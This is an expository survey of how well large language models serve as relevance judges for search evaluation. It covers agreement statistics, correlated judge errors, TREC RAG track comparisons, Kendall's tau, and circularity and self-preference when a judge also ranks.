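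The highest values are probably overestimates. The participants who supplied criteria also made the remarks from which the labels were taken, though this can't explain the 0.65, which was obtained with criteria from the earlier research. Leaving out ambiguous tasks also removes the cases on which people and models are most likely to disagree. With only 19 tasks, a gap of 0.05 between two lists of criteria could easily be due to chance.

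Correia and colleagues also tried adding structured specialist knowledge about drilling to the prompt. This raised GPT-4o's kappa with the main expert from 0.17 to 0.33 but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 0.40 to 0.16. Even with the better prompt, GPT-4o found 94% of the relevant reports, but only 52% of the reports it called relevant were. Their trained classifier did much better than GPT-4o on queries it had seen examples of, but about the same on new queries, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.674 against GPT-4o's 0.671.

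How much of a document the judge reads can matter as much as the criteria. Sebastian and Hoppe's GPT-3.5 judge, using the participants' five criteria, had a kappa of 0.26 when it read only the first 5,000 characters of each document and 0.61 when it read ten excerpts from across the document.

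## What does agreement with a second model show?

Human assessors are slow and expensive, so developers often check an LLM judge against another LLM. Usually, one model labels the whole pool, and a second relabels a sample with the same prompt. The developers then report the kappa between the two and treat a high value as evidence that the labels are good.

Agreement with a second model measures reliability, which means that a passage's label doesn't depend much on which model assigned it. Developers usually also care about validity, which means that the label is right, or at least that a careful person who wanted the same information would give it too. Labels can be reliable without being valid. For example, two judges that gave a 3 to every long passage and a 0 to every short one would have a kappa of 1, but their labels would be useless.

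Norman and colleagues tested judges that choose the better of two chatbot answers, which is a different task from relevance labelling. They ran each comparison several times and swapped the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with test-retest reliability above 0.95. Yet Qwen 3 8B favoured one of the two positions in about 69% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 63%, where an unbiased judge would be at 50%. Rerunning a judge doesn't reveal this kind of bias, because the bias recurs. A second judge reveals it only if its biases are different.

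### How two judges can agree and both be wrong

Two hypothetical judges label the same 100 passages, half of which are relevant, as relevant or non-relevant. Each gets 80 right, with its mistakes split evenly between the two classes. If their mistakes are independent, both judges are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of passages and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. With only two possible labels, they give the same label when both are wrong, so they agree on 68% of passages. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.36.

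Now suppose the same two judges agree on 90% of passages, for a kappa of 0.80. Exactly one judge is wrong on each of the 10 disputed passages, and since the judges are equally accurate, each is wrong on 5. Each judge still makes 20 mistakes in total, so the other 15 must be on passages where the two agree. Both are therefore wrong on 15% of passages, nearly four times as often as before.

The judges are as accurate as before, but a label they agree on is now less likely to be right. With independent mistakes, 64 of the 68 shared labels are right, or 94%. With a kappa of 0.80, 75 of 90 are right, or 83%. For judges of a given accuracy, a higher kappa means that the second judge is a weaker check on the first.

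The general relation for binary labels is

$$W=\frac{1+P_o-p_A-p_B}{2}$$

where $W$ is the share of passages on which both judges are wrong, $P_o$ is raw agreement, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two judges' accuracies. Comparing the judges' labels gives $P_o$ and nothing else. An agreement of 90% fits two judges that average 95% accuracy and never make the same mistake. It also fits two judges that average 55% and are wrong together on 40% of passages. Only somebody who knows the right labels can tell these cases apart.

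A high kappa can't establish that either judge is good enough, but a low one can rule out the pair for a demanding use. Because $W$ can't be negative, the judges' average accuracy is at most $(1+P_o)/2$. If two judges agree on only 70% of binary labels, their average accuracy is at most 85%, so at least one of them is wrong on 15% of passages or more.

On the full scale from 0 to 3, two judges can both be wrong about a passage and still disagree, since there are three wrong grades. Shared mistakes are therefore a smaller problem than with binary labels if the judges err in random directions, and about the same problem if they err in the same direction.

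### Do LLM judges make the same mistakes?

The most detailed measurement of how often real judges are wrong together comes from a task other than relevance judging. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct.

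Each model was right 64% to 72% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote of the nine would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such pair. All nine gave the same label on 319 pairs, and 29 of those labels were wrong.

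Kohli summarises this as an effective number of judges. Let $\bar\phi$ be the average correlation between two judges' mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they are identical. Then $k$ judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. By the same formula, a judge and one second opinion are worth about 1.4. In the earlier example with two 80%-accurate judges, a correlation of 0.39 would give an agreement of 81% and a kappa of 0.61, and the judges would be wrong together on 10% of passages.

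Hard items explain part of the overlap, since everybody tends to fail on the same ones. A third of the sentence pairs were the ones on which the 100 people had disagreed most, and a "mistake" there may just mean siding with a large minority. But Kohli allowed for difficulty when simulating the independent judges, and it accounted for only 7% of the shortfall. By the same measure, the effective number for human annotators was 5.8. The effective number for the models also stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on two other sets of sentence pairs, with different prompts, and on a task of choosing between two answers.

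*CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports a similar result for two LLM judges marking answers to riddles from different cultures. The judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with kappas around 0.8, but shared about two-thirds of their errors.

Neither task is relevance labelling, and nobody seems to have made the same calculation for it. But leniency is an obvious way for relevance judges to make the same mistakes. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that, on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning data, models gave a higher grade than the assessor far more often than a lower one. Most of these errors were mild, with non-relevant passages getting a middling grade and rarely the top one. If nearly all mistakes are grades that are too high, two judges that are both wrong about a passage will often be wrong in the same way.

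In an invented example, 30 of 100 passages are relevant, and two judges each accept all 30 plus 30 of the other 70. If both tend to wrongly accept the same kind of passage, such as one that repeats the query's words, they might share 25 of those 30 mistakes. They then disagree on only 10 passages, and their kappa with each other is 0.79, but each one's kappa with an accurate assessor is 0.44. If they had made their 30 mistakes independently, they would have shared about 13, and their kappa with each other would have been 0.29.

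### The pattern in Brazilian legal documents

*NormasTCU* allows all three comparisons on the same 812 query-document pairs, because four experts labelled most of them and three models labelled all of them. The models were GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Sabiazinho-4, which a Brazilian company built for Portuguese. The researchers call all three proprietary because they used them through their owners' services, but DeepSeek also publishes V3.2's weights. Each model labelled every pair twice, once with a prompt asking only for the grade and once with a prompt asking for a short reason first, which makes six sets of labels.

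| Who is compared | Quadratic-weighted kappa, three grades |
|---|---|
| Two sets of model labels | 0.63–0.91 |
| Two experts | 0.55–0.73 |
| A set of model labels and an expert | 0.32–0.53 |

The 0.91 measures agreement between GPT-5-mini's own labels under the two prompts. The corresponding figures are 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.83 for Sabiazinho-4. These results show that the labels are stable when the prompt changes, but they should not be presented as agreement between different models.

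The 0.63 comes from two different models and is the lowest agreement between any two sets of model labels, but it is still higher than the best agreement between a model and an expert. A developer who had compared only the models would have found "substantial" agreement or better in every case, with no sign that the models' agreement with the experts was fair to moderate.

The models' leniency explains at least part of the gap. All six sets of model labels have fewer documents marked irrelevant than any of the experts' sets, and the models that graded most generously agreed least with the experts. The experts often disagreed with each other too, which makes it harder to tell who was being generous, so the documents on which they were unanimous give clearer evidence. There were 360 documents that every expert who judged them marked irrelevant. With the shorter prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 also marked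 77% of these irrelevant, Sabiazinho-4 62%, and GPT-5-mini 51%.

The models may also agree closely because they interpret ambiguous queries the same way, even if none of them makes a mistake. For example, one query is *regimento interno*, or "rules of procedure". The Brazilian audit court that owns the collection has such rules, its training institute has its own, and several later acts amended both. One expert might accept all of these documents, while another might accept only the court's own rules and treat the amendments as partly relevant. Both readings are defensible, and employees who type the query presumably differ in the same way. If all the models settle on one reading, they'll agree with each other more than the experts do, but that reading may not be the one most searchers have in mind.

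This is close to Faggioli and colleagues' main objection, which Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz repeat in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can’t Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). They argue that "LLMs are not people" and that search systems exist to serve people. They also mention the circularity of having LLMs evaluate the output of other LLMs. Checking one LLM against a second doesn't remove that circularity, because it adds no human judgment.

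### Asking a third reader to settle disputes

When a judge and an assessor disagree, a researcher can ask somebody else to decide. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) did this in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, but for citation support rather than relevance. Citation support is whether a passage cited in a RAG answer backs up the sentence that cites it, and it is labeled as full, partial or no support.

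For 22 topics, NIST's assessors labeled sentences from scratch, and their labels matched GPT-4o's for 56% of sentences. For 14 other topics, they could see and change GPT-4o's label, and the match was 72%. Thakur and colleagues then drew 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in all, and gave them to an independent assessor and to Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model that got the same prompt as GPT-4o. The table shows Cohen's kappa, first for the from-scratch topics and then for those where the first assessor had seen GPT-4o's label.

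| | With GPT-4o | With the first assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessor | 0.29 / 0.27 | −0.03 / 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.60 / 0.46 | −0.20 / −0.06 |

Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative for this task. The independent assessor sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first assessor, by 51% to 31% on the from-scratch topics, and gave the remaining 18% a label that neither had chosen.

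The sample exaggerates the difference, though, because it contains only items that GPT-4o and the first assessor labeled differently. A third reader who agrees with one has to disagree with the other, which largely explains the near-zero kappas with the first assessor. Disagreements made up 44% of the from-scratch items, so a 20-point lead among them is a lead of about 9 points over all items. Nobody rechecked the other 56%, where GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, so the recheck could not find mistakes they shared.

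Llama agreed with GPT-4o about twice as closely as the independent assessor did. Both models gave "partial support" to about half of the disputed sentences, while the independent assessor gave "full support" to half of them and the first assessor gave "no support" to 47%. The two models seem to share a tendency to choose the middle label that neither person had. If GPT-4o had been checked only against Llama, it would have looked much better than it did against the independent assessor.

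The kappa of 0.60 comes from a different task, a three-level scale, and a sample made up entirely of items on which GPT-4o and a person had disagreed. It therefore isn't comparable with a kappa for relevance labels from an ordinary pool, and it can't be used as a baseline for relevance judges or as a typical level of agreement between a proprietary judge and an open-weight one.

Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for relevance in *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*. The passages were about 18,000 transcripts of two-minute podcast segments that TREC assessors had labelled. GPT-4o and four small open-weight models, from the Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each relabelled all of them on a scale from 0 to 3.

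The five models often agreed with each other against the assessor, nearly always by giving a higher grade. In the 2021 data, all five models gave a 2 or 3 to 1,014 segments that the assessor had graded 0, and the reverse happened for 28 segments. In the 2020 data the counts were 234 and 11. Five judges making independent mistakes would hardly ever produce this pattern, so either the models share a bias or the assessors were wrong.

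Mansour and colleagues randomly sampled 22 of the 826 segments where the assessor's grade and the models' majority grade were furthest apart, and three senior researchers in the field labelled them independently. Their agreement with the models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71 to 0.86, about the same as their agreement with each other (0.67 to 0.82). Their agreement with the TREC assessors was −0.55 to −0.77. The strongly negative values again result from how the sample was chosen, but the experts sided with the models, so the models' shared judgments seem to have been right on these segments.

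Twenty-two extreme cases can't show how often that happens, but they are consistent with another pattern in the data. The share of segments on which all five models disagreed with an assessor's 0 rose from 2.5% in 2020 to 11.4% in 2021, with the same models and the same prompt. A change in the topics or in the assessors' work is a more likely cause than a change in the models' bias. The assessors also had more information, since they could hear the audio and read the text around each segment. Mansour and colleagues don't say whether the three experts could do the same.

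Both studies therefore leave out the most important group, the labels on which everybody agreed. Reviewing only disputed items shows who is more often right in a dispute, but not whether the agreed labels are correct. A fair check needs a random sample of both disputed and agreed labels, even though most of the agreed ones will turn out to be correct.

The adjudicator also shouldn't see the existing labels. The rise from 56% to 72% in Thakur and colleagues' data suggests why, although the two figures come from different topics. *NormasTCU* mentions a more extreme case, in which an expert reviewed a model's relevance scores for JurisTCU, another Brazilian legal collection, and confirmed them all. JurisTCU's creators warned that confirmation bias can do this. For Quati, a collection of Portuguese web passages, people labelled a sample for comparison with the model's labels, and the four-grade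 kappa between them was 0.31. Web passages may be harder to label than court decisions, but full agreement from a reviewer who can see the model's scores deserves little weight.

### What a second model is good for

A second model can identify passages worth an assessor's time, though it can't confirm that the first model's labels are correct. With binary labels, one of the two judges must be wrong on each disputed passage. If the judges are equally accurate, the first is wrong on half of these passages, compared with 20% of all passages in the running example. An assessor who reads the disputed passages therefore finds 2.5 times as many of the first judge's mistakes per passage as one who reads passages at random.

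The more mistakes two judges share, the fewer we can find by comparing their labels. This table extends the example of 100 passages and two judges with 20 mistakes each. The middle rows use the lowest, average and highest correlations that Kohli found between pairs of models.

| Correlation between mistakes | Kappa between the judges | Disputed passages | First judge's mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
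| 0 (independent) | 0.36 | 32 | 16 of 20 |
| 0.16 | 0.46 | 27 | 13 of 20 |
| 0.39 | 0.61 | 19 | 10 of 20 |
| 0.60 | 0.74 | 13 | 6 of 20 |
| 0.69 | 0.80 | 10 | 5 of 20 |

Among second judges that are as accurate as the first, the one with the lowest kappa is the most useful for finding the first judge's mistakes. Accuracy matters because a bad judge also has a low kappa. If the first judge is right on 80 of 100 passages, the second is right on only 60, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 44 passages, and the first judge is wrong on just 12 of those. A developer without human labels can't tell whether a second judge is usefully different or merely worse. Even a modest set of human labels lets the developer calculate the correlation between the judges' mistakes and pick a second judge that makes different ones.

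In *CulturalRiddles*, people disagreed with each other more often on the answers where the two LLM judges disagreed. If the same holds for relevance, many disputed passages won't have a clear right label, and a single assessor's decision won't settle them. They may still be useful for finding queries that need a clearer statement of what the searcher wants, or passages on the border between two grades.

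The second use is to find faults in the prompt. UMBRELA's two descriptions of the scale conflict over passages that stay on topic without answering the query, so two models can grade these passages differently. A developer who sees many passages with a 1 from one judge and a 3 from the other should read a dozen of them before blaming either model. If one judge gives many 0s where the other gives 2s and 3s, the fault may instead be a parser that turns unreadable replies into zeros. These patterns are visible in the full table of counts but not in a single kappa.

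Comparing two models reveals a problem with an instruction only if the models interpret it differently. If a prompt clearly tells both judges to do the wrong thing, they'll both do it and kappa will be high. The comparison also won't reveal that both prompts are missing something, such as the description of the information need that a TREC assessor would have had. Giving the second judge a prompt that somebody else wrote independently removes some of these shared errors, but then a disagreement could come from either the model or the prompt. Running both models with both prompts separates the two effects.

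The third use is to notice that one judge is more lenient than another, and here too what the developer learns depends on the choice of second judge. On a scale from 0 to 2, the label counts in *NormasTCU* give average grades with the shorter prompt of 0.67 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.06 for both GPT-5-mini and Sabiazinho-4, compared with about 0.59 for the experts. A developer who used GPT-5-mini and checked it against DeepSeek-V3.2 would have seen a gap of 0.39 and had a good reason to ask an assessor which model was closer. Checking it against Sabiazinho-4 would have shown no difference in the average grade, although both models averaged almost half a grade above the experts.

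## Does the choice of judge change which search system wins?

Developers usually collect relevance labels to choose between search systems, so a judge that grades too generously can still be useful if its labels put the systems in the right order. For example, most of LLaMA-3-8B's grades on the 2023 Deep Learning data differed from the assessors', but both sets of grades ranked the systems in nearly the same order.

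### How Kendall's tau works

Tau compares two rankings of the same systems one pair at a time. Suppose four systems get these nDCG scores:

| System | Assessors' labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.31 | 0.60 |

Four systems make six pairs. The two sets of labels agree on the order of five pairs and disagree only on A and B. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, as a share of all pairs:

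$$\tau=\frac{n_{\text{same}}-n_{\text{opposite}}}{n(n-1)/2}=\frac{5-1}{6}=0.67$$

If there are no ties, the share of system pairs that the two sets of labels rank in opposite order is $(1-\tau)/2$. At a tau of 0.90, that is 5% of pairs.

Tau depends only on the order of the systems, so the judge's leniency in this example does not lower it. Tau also counts every pair equally. If the judge had swapped C and D instead of A and B, tau would still be 0.67, but the judge would have picked the right winner.

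### When label errors cancel and when they don't

A system's score is an average over queries, so a judge's random errors on individual queries mostly cancel out. Suppose the assessors' labels put system A ahead of system B by 0.03 on average, and the judge's errors shift the gap on each query at random, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard deviation of the error in the average gap shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, to 0.029 for 27 queries and 0.009 for 301.

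If the judge is also biased toward B's kind of system by 0.04 on every query, averaging over queries does not reduce that bias. The table shows how often the judge's labels would then put B ahead.

| Queries | Random errors only | Random errors and a preference for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 53% |
| 27 | 15% | 64% |
| 100 | 2% | 75% |
| 301 | under 0.1% | 88% |

With random errors, more queries fix the problem. With a preference, more queries make the wrong answer more certain.

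Disagreements between people seem mostly not to change which search system wins. Ellen Voorhees showed in 1998 that assessors differ about relevance without changing the order of systems in a TREC evaluation. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) says this surprised him so much that he tried labels drawn at random from the pool, which made the best systems look like the worst ones. Aslam and Savell explained in 2003 that random labels favour systems that return the same documents as other systems. Very good systems and bad ones both return documents that no other system finds, so both score poorly.

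Re-rankers used as judges can disagree with assessors on many passages and still rank search systems similarly. In tests by Meng and colleagues on the 2022 Deep Learning data, the largest monoT5 model had a binary kappa of only 0.28 with the assessors, against 0.42 for UMBRELA with GPT-4o. When they scored systems by mean average precision over the top 100 results, which depends on many passages per query, tau was 0.88 for monoT5 and 0.91 for UMBRELA. When the score depended only on the rank of the first relevant passage, tau fell to 0.70 and 0.77. One wrong label near the top can change that score sharply, so labeling errors within a query are less likely to average out.

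The measures on which LLM and human labels rank systems similarly vary between collections. Fernandes and Pereira cite studies of Brazilian Portuguese collections in which the two sets of labels ranked systems similarly by nDCG and by the position of the first relevant result, but not by precision or recall over the top 10.

### The TREC 2024 study

The largest test of this question on live TREC data comes from the 2024 RAG track. Upadhyay and colleagues collected 77 runs (a run is one system's results for all the queries) from 19 teams, counting five baseline runs from the organisers. They then compared four ways of labelling the pools:

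- Fully manual: NIST's assessors read every passage in the pool.
- Manual with filtering: UMBRELA removed the passages it graded 0, and the assessors labelled the rest without seeing its grades.
- Manual post-editing: UMBRELA removed its 0s, and the assessors saw its grades for the rest and could change them.
- Fully automatic: UMBRELA's labels stood as they were.

The organisers released the queries only weeks before the deadline, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have been trained on labels for them. The assessors chose which queries to work on, and each query got only one of the three manual treatments. The table compares how runs rank by nDCG@20 under UMBRELA's labels with how they rank under each kind of NIST label.

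| What the assessors did | Queries | Passages they read per query | Tau, whole runs | Tau, average of single queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 27 | 332 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| Manual with filtering | 29 | 188 | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Manual post-editing | 30 | 195 | 0.867 | 0.718 |

Ranking runs by UMBRELA's labels instead of the fully manual ones reversed about 5% of pairs of runs when scores were averaged over 27 queries, and about 22% on a typical single query. When Upadhyay and colleagues drew random subsets of the queries, tau averaged 0.811 with 18 queries and 0.768 with 9, a drop that random errors would produce. They conclude that about ten queries can be enough for a reasonable ranking. That seems generous, since a tau of 0.768 means that more than one pair in ten is reversed.

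Scoring more of each list also helped. With nDCG@100, tau for whole runs against the fully manual labels was 0.944. But the top 20 passages matter most for RAG, because systems typically pass those to the model that writes the answer.

The labels behind these rankings differed a good deal. On the 27 fully manual queries, UMBRELA graded an average of 110 passages per query as 2 or 3, while the assessors gave those grades to 84. UMBRELA gave a 3 to 384 passages that the assessors graded 2, and both gave a 3 to 263. For a query on what Marius changed in the Roman empire, UMBRELA gave a 3 to a list of quiz clues that describe Marius without naming him, and the assessor gave it a 0. For a query on why cancer rates are higher on the east coast, the assessor gave a 3 to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, and UMBRELA gave it a 0. Mistakes like these probably have little to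 do with which system found the passage, so they tend to cancel out when systems are compared.

The study also tested having the model help assessors through filtering and post-editing. This cut their reading by about 40%, but the rankings from the resulting labels looked no closer to the fully manual ranking than UMBRELA's did. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that paying people to check the labels has no obvious benefit.

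The comparison between the three groups of assessors is weaker evidence than the tau of 0.89, because each group worked on different queries, about 30 each. It mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the queries and could easily miss a moderate gain. The rise in single-query tau from 0.553 to 0.718 doesn't show that post-editing produced better labels, because the assessors could see UMBRELA's grades. They sometimes overruled UMBRELA, lowering 182 passages from 3 to 2 and raising 75 from 1 to 3. No second assessor judged the same queries, so we don't know what tau two people would have reached.

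### TREC 2025: an ensemble of judges

The 2025 track repeated the comparison with longer queries, called narratives, and with an ensemble of five judges instead of GPT-4o alone. In their overview of the track, Upadhyay and colleagues compare the ensemble's labels with NIST's on 22 narratives. They report a strong correlation between the overall scores of the 46 runs, but much more scatter on single narratives, as in 2024. Agreement was again closer when the score covered 100 results.

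The overview lists every run's score under both the assessors' and the ensemble's labels. On nDCG@30, the two rankings disagree on 41 of 1,035 pairs of runs, a tau of 0.92, and have the same two runs in first and second place. Nearly every run scores slightly lower under the ensemble's labels, whereas LLM judges usually inflate scores. The reason may be the prompt's instructions not to count a part of the narrative that a passage merely mentions, and to take off a grade or two for irrelevant material.

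Because the ensemble mixes proprietary and open-weight models, its tau says nothing about how well either kind would have done alone.

### Telling the best systems apart

Clarke and Dietz, in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can’t Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reject the conclusion that UMBRELA can replace assessors, and part of their case concerns tau. A TREC track attracts some poor systems, which any sensible judge will rank at the bottom, and each one adds dozens of pairs that are easy to order. With 75 runs, only 190 of the 2,775 pairs are between two top-20 runs, so overall tau hardly reflects how well a judge orders the best systems.

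When Clarke and Dietz recalculated tau for the 2024 data on only the top 20 runs, it fell from 0.89 to 0.51, so UMBRELA and NIST ordered about a quarter of those pairs differently. UMBRELA's top run ranked fifth under NIST's labels, and NIST's top run ranked sixth under UMBRELA's. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) also finds that model labels rank the top-performing systems unfairly. Researchers mostly need to know whether a new method beats the best existing one, so they care most about the order of the top systems.

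Tau also drops in the 2025 scores, to 0.51 among NIST's top ten runs, but noise may be part of the reason. Eleven of the 45 pairs are in opposite order, and ten of those eleven involve six runs that NIST's labels place within 0.013 of one another. A test on 22 narratives can't establish which of those six is best, whoever does the labelling, and a second team of assessors might well have ordered them differently too. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the 2024 differences may be noise, since the comparison had 27 queries and no error bars.

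Balog and colleagues ruled out that explanation by building systems whose true order they knew. For each query in the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning data, they took the top 100 passages from a BM25 keyword search and sorted them by the assessors' grades. They then made progressively worse versions of this "oracle" ranking by swapping good passages at the top with bad ones at the bottom. This gave six rankings, and the difference between any two was statistically significant under the assessors' labels. Four Gemini models then acted as judges.

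| Judge | Four-grade kappa, 2019 / 2020 | Tau on the six rankings, 2019 / 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1 Nano | 0.00 / −0.01 | −0.07 / 0.07 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.60 / 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.60 / 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.60 / 0.87 |

The three larger judges each reversed three of the 15 pairs of rankings in 2019 and one in 2020. Their tau was therefore identical in each year, even though Gemini 1.5 Flash's kappa was nearly twice Gemini 1 Pro's in 2019, so above some minimum quality the choice of judge made no difference here. Nano fell below that minimum. It gave every ranking about the same score and ordered them no better than chance.

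Judges can also get the size of a gap between systems wrong. On the 2019 data, RankT5, a fine-tuned re-ranker, scored well above an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model under the assessors' labels, by 0.731 to 0.673. Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, the scores were 0.916 and 0.881, both so near the maximum that there was little room for a difference. The gap was no longer significant, so a developer who saw only those labels would have had no good evidence for choosing RankT5.

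### Using the judge as a ranker

Judges and rankers both predict how relevant a passage is, so anyone can use a judge to rank passages by grading them and sorting by grade. A system built this way repeats the judge's mistakes, so scoring it with the same judge's labels can overstate its quality. Suppose the judge correctly gives two passages a 3 and a 2 but wrongly gives a useless passage a 3. If the system ranks the useless passage first, its nDCG is 1.00 under the judge's labels. Under the assessor's labels, which are 0, 3 and 2 in ranked order, its nDCG is 0.68.

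Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo entered a run in the 2024 track to demonstrate this:

1. They pooled the top 20 results from each of 15 preliminary runs.
2. GPT-4o graded the pooled passages, using the prompt of Faggioli and colleagues.
3. GPT-4o compared the passages with the best grades two at a time.
4. They sorted the passages by the results of the comparisons, broke ties by grade, and broke any remaining ties by rank in the preliminary runs.

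The run came fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under NIST's. It used the same model as UMBRELA but a different prompt, so keeping the prompt secret wouldn't have prevented the difference in rank.

Ranking with a judge isn't cheating in itself, and it often works. The same team re-ranked the track's baseline run with an LLM relevance prompt and moved it from ninth place to fourth under NIST's labels. The problem is that the judge's labels can no longer measure the improvement. To estimate how bad this could get, Clarke and Dietz re-sorted every run in the track by UMBRELA's own labels and scored the results twice:

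| Runs compared | Tau, original runs | Tau, runs re-sorted by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

The re-sorted runs were consistently better than the originals under NIST's labels, so a developer would have good reason to re-sort. But twelve of them scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels and only 0.68 to 0.72 with NIST's. The −0.40 is weak evidence, because five runs make only ten pairs and these runs were nearly tied under NIST's labels. The fall among the top 60 is stronger evidence.

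This is circularity, where the same model, or one much like it, both produces the results and scores them. The simulation is an extreme case because every team used the judge's exact labels. In 2025, half of NIST's top ten runs used a language model to generate text somewhere in the search process, and tau over all runs was still 0.92. This suggests that using language models for search isn't enough to make the evaluation unreliable, though using the judge itself might be. Clarke and Dietz expect the correlation to weaken in later years as developers build judges into their systems in subtler ways, and the 2025 result doesn't rule that out.

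### Soboroff's ceiling

Soboroff, who works on TREC at NIST, argues more generally that no system can score higher than one that reproduces the labels exactly. A system that finds a relevant passage loses points if the passage is labeled irrelevant or has no label. The test therefore can't measure performance beyond the labeler's. With human labels that limit is human performance, which search engineers are aiming for, but with a model's labels it is the performance of that model, which is probably also a component of the systems under test. Soboroff adds that a better model released next year will look worse than the old one, because it will disagree with the old one's labels.

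This reasoning is sound, but it applies only to systems close to a perfect score. The best run in 2025 had an nDCG@30 of 0.68 under the ensemble's labels, so a better system had plenty of room to score higher. A new model would score below a perfect copy of the old judge, but it could still score above every other system if the old judge is right about most passages. Limited compute also keeps the judge and the search system separate for now. A developer can run a large model on a few hundred pooled passages per query, but a search engine has to get through 113.5 million. Soboroff regards that as an engineering problem that better hardware and smaller models will solve.

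In the re-sorting simulation, twelve runs scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels, which left almost no room to distinguish them. With NIST's labels, all twelve were still far from a perfect score.

Soboroff objects to making a test collection from a prompt alone, but he allows some other uses of models. A model can produce the relevance labels if it has information that the systems lack, for example from fine-tuning on assessors' labels for the test queries. Model labels may also be good enough as noisy training data, and a model might flag an assessor's mistakes during judging.

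### Do judges favour their own kind?

Self-preference is the milder form of circularity, in which a judge favours systems built on the same model or family without anyone intending it. To look for it, Balog and colleagues added real rankers to their oracle rankings. Each ranker re-ranked the same 100 BM25 results per query. The table gives nDCG@10 for a few of these rankers, computed with the assessors' labels and with Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

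| Ranking | Assessors, 2019 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2019 | Assessors, 2020 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, no re-ranking | 0.506 | 0.712 | 0.483 | 0.719 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 | 0.696 | 0.899 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 | 0.699 | 0.933 |
| Most damaged oracle | 0.713 | 0.783 | 0.672 | 0.746 |
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.824 |

The perfect oracle easily beats every ranker based on a language model when the assessors' labels are used, but loses to all of them when Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels are used. Balog and colleagues were the first to measure this bias towards rankers based on language models, which they call clear and substantial.

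In the table, Gemini 1.5 Pro doesn't favour the language models over plain keyword search. The Gemini ranker leads BM25 by 0.241 under the assessors' labels and 0.235 under the judge's in 2019, and by 0.216 and 0.214 in 2020. Only the oracles lose ground under the judge's labels. They copy one assessor's grades, including the mistakes, so any other labeller, human or not, would score them lower. Testing whether Gemini lowers their scores more than a person would requires scoring the same rankings with a second assessor's labels.

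The results show that the judge and the rankers agree on some judgments that the assessors don't share. There is also a hint that the judge favors rankers from its own model family. On the 2020 data, the assessors' labels put the Gemini ranker slightly behind one based on Google's FLAN-UL2 (0.699 to 0.718), but the difference wasn't significant. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels put the Gemini ranker ahead (0.933 to 0.917), a statistically significant difference.

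Balog and colleagues found no sign that an LLM judge favors LLM-written text. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 4,000 passages and gave both versions to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which graded the rewritten ones no higher and, if anything, gave them slightly more low grades.

Self-preference is much clearer when re-rankers are also the judges. Meng and colleagues had each judge score nine runs: BM25 alone, and BM25 with each of the eight re-rankers. Every judge tended to score its own re-ranker highest and others from its family next highest. For example, RankLLaMA-7B's labels put RankLLaMA-7B first and RankLLaMA-13B second, and RankLLaMA-13B's labels reversed that order.

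Much of the advantage a ranker has when the same model judges it follows from how the scores are used. If the model ranks passages by score and calls a passage relevant when its score is at least $t$, every passage it calls relevant comes before every passage it calls irrelevant. Its ranking is therefore perfect by its own judgments, whatever the passages contain.

The preference across families can't have the same cause. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges rated each other's re-rankers well but put the Rank1 models, which reason before answering, close to BM25 in some cases. Under the assessors' labels, Rank1 also scored below the other two families, but far above BM25. On the 2019 data, mean average precision was 0.40 to 0.42 for Rank1, 0.43 to 0.46 for the others and 0.25 for BM25. Even these scores may be unfair to Rank1, because assessors had labelled only 81% to 85% of its top ten passages,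 against 95% or more for the others, and unlabelled passages counted as irrelevant. Assessors' labels therefore also miss some of the passages that new kinds of system rank highly, because of which passages were pooled for labelling and not because of the assessors' opinions.

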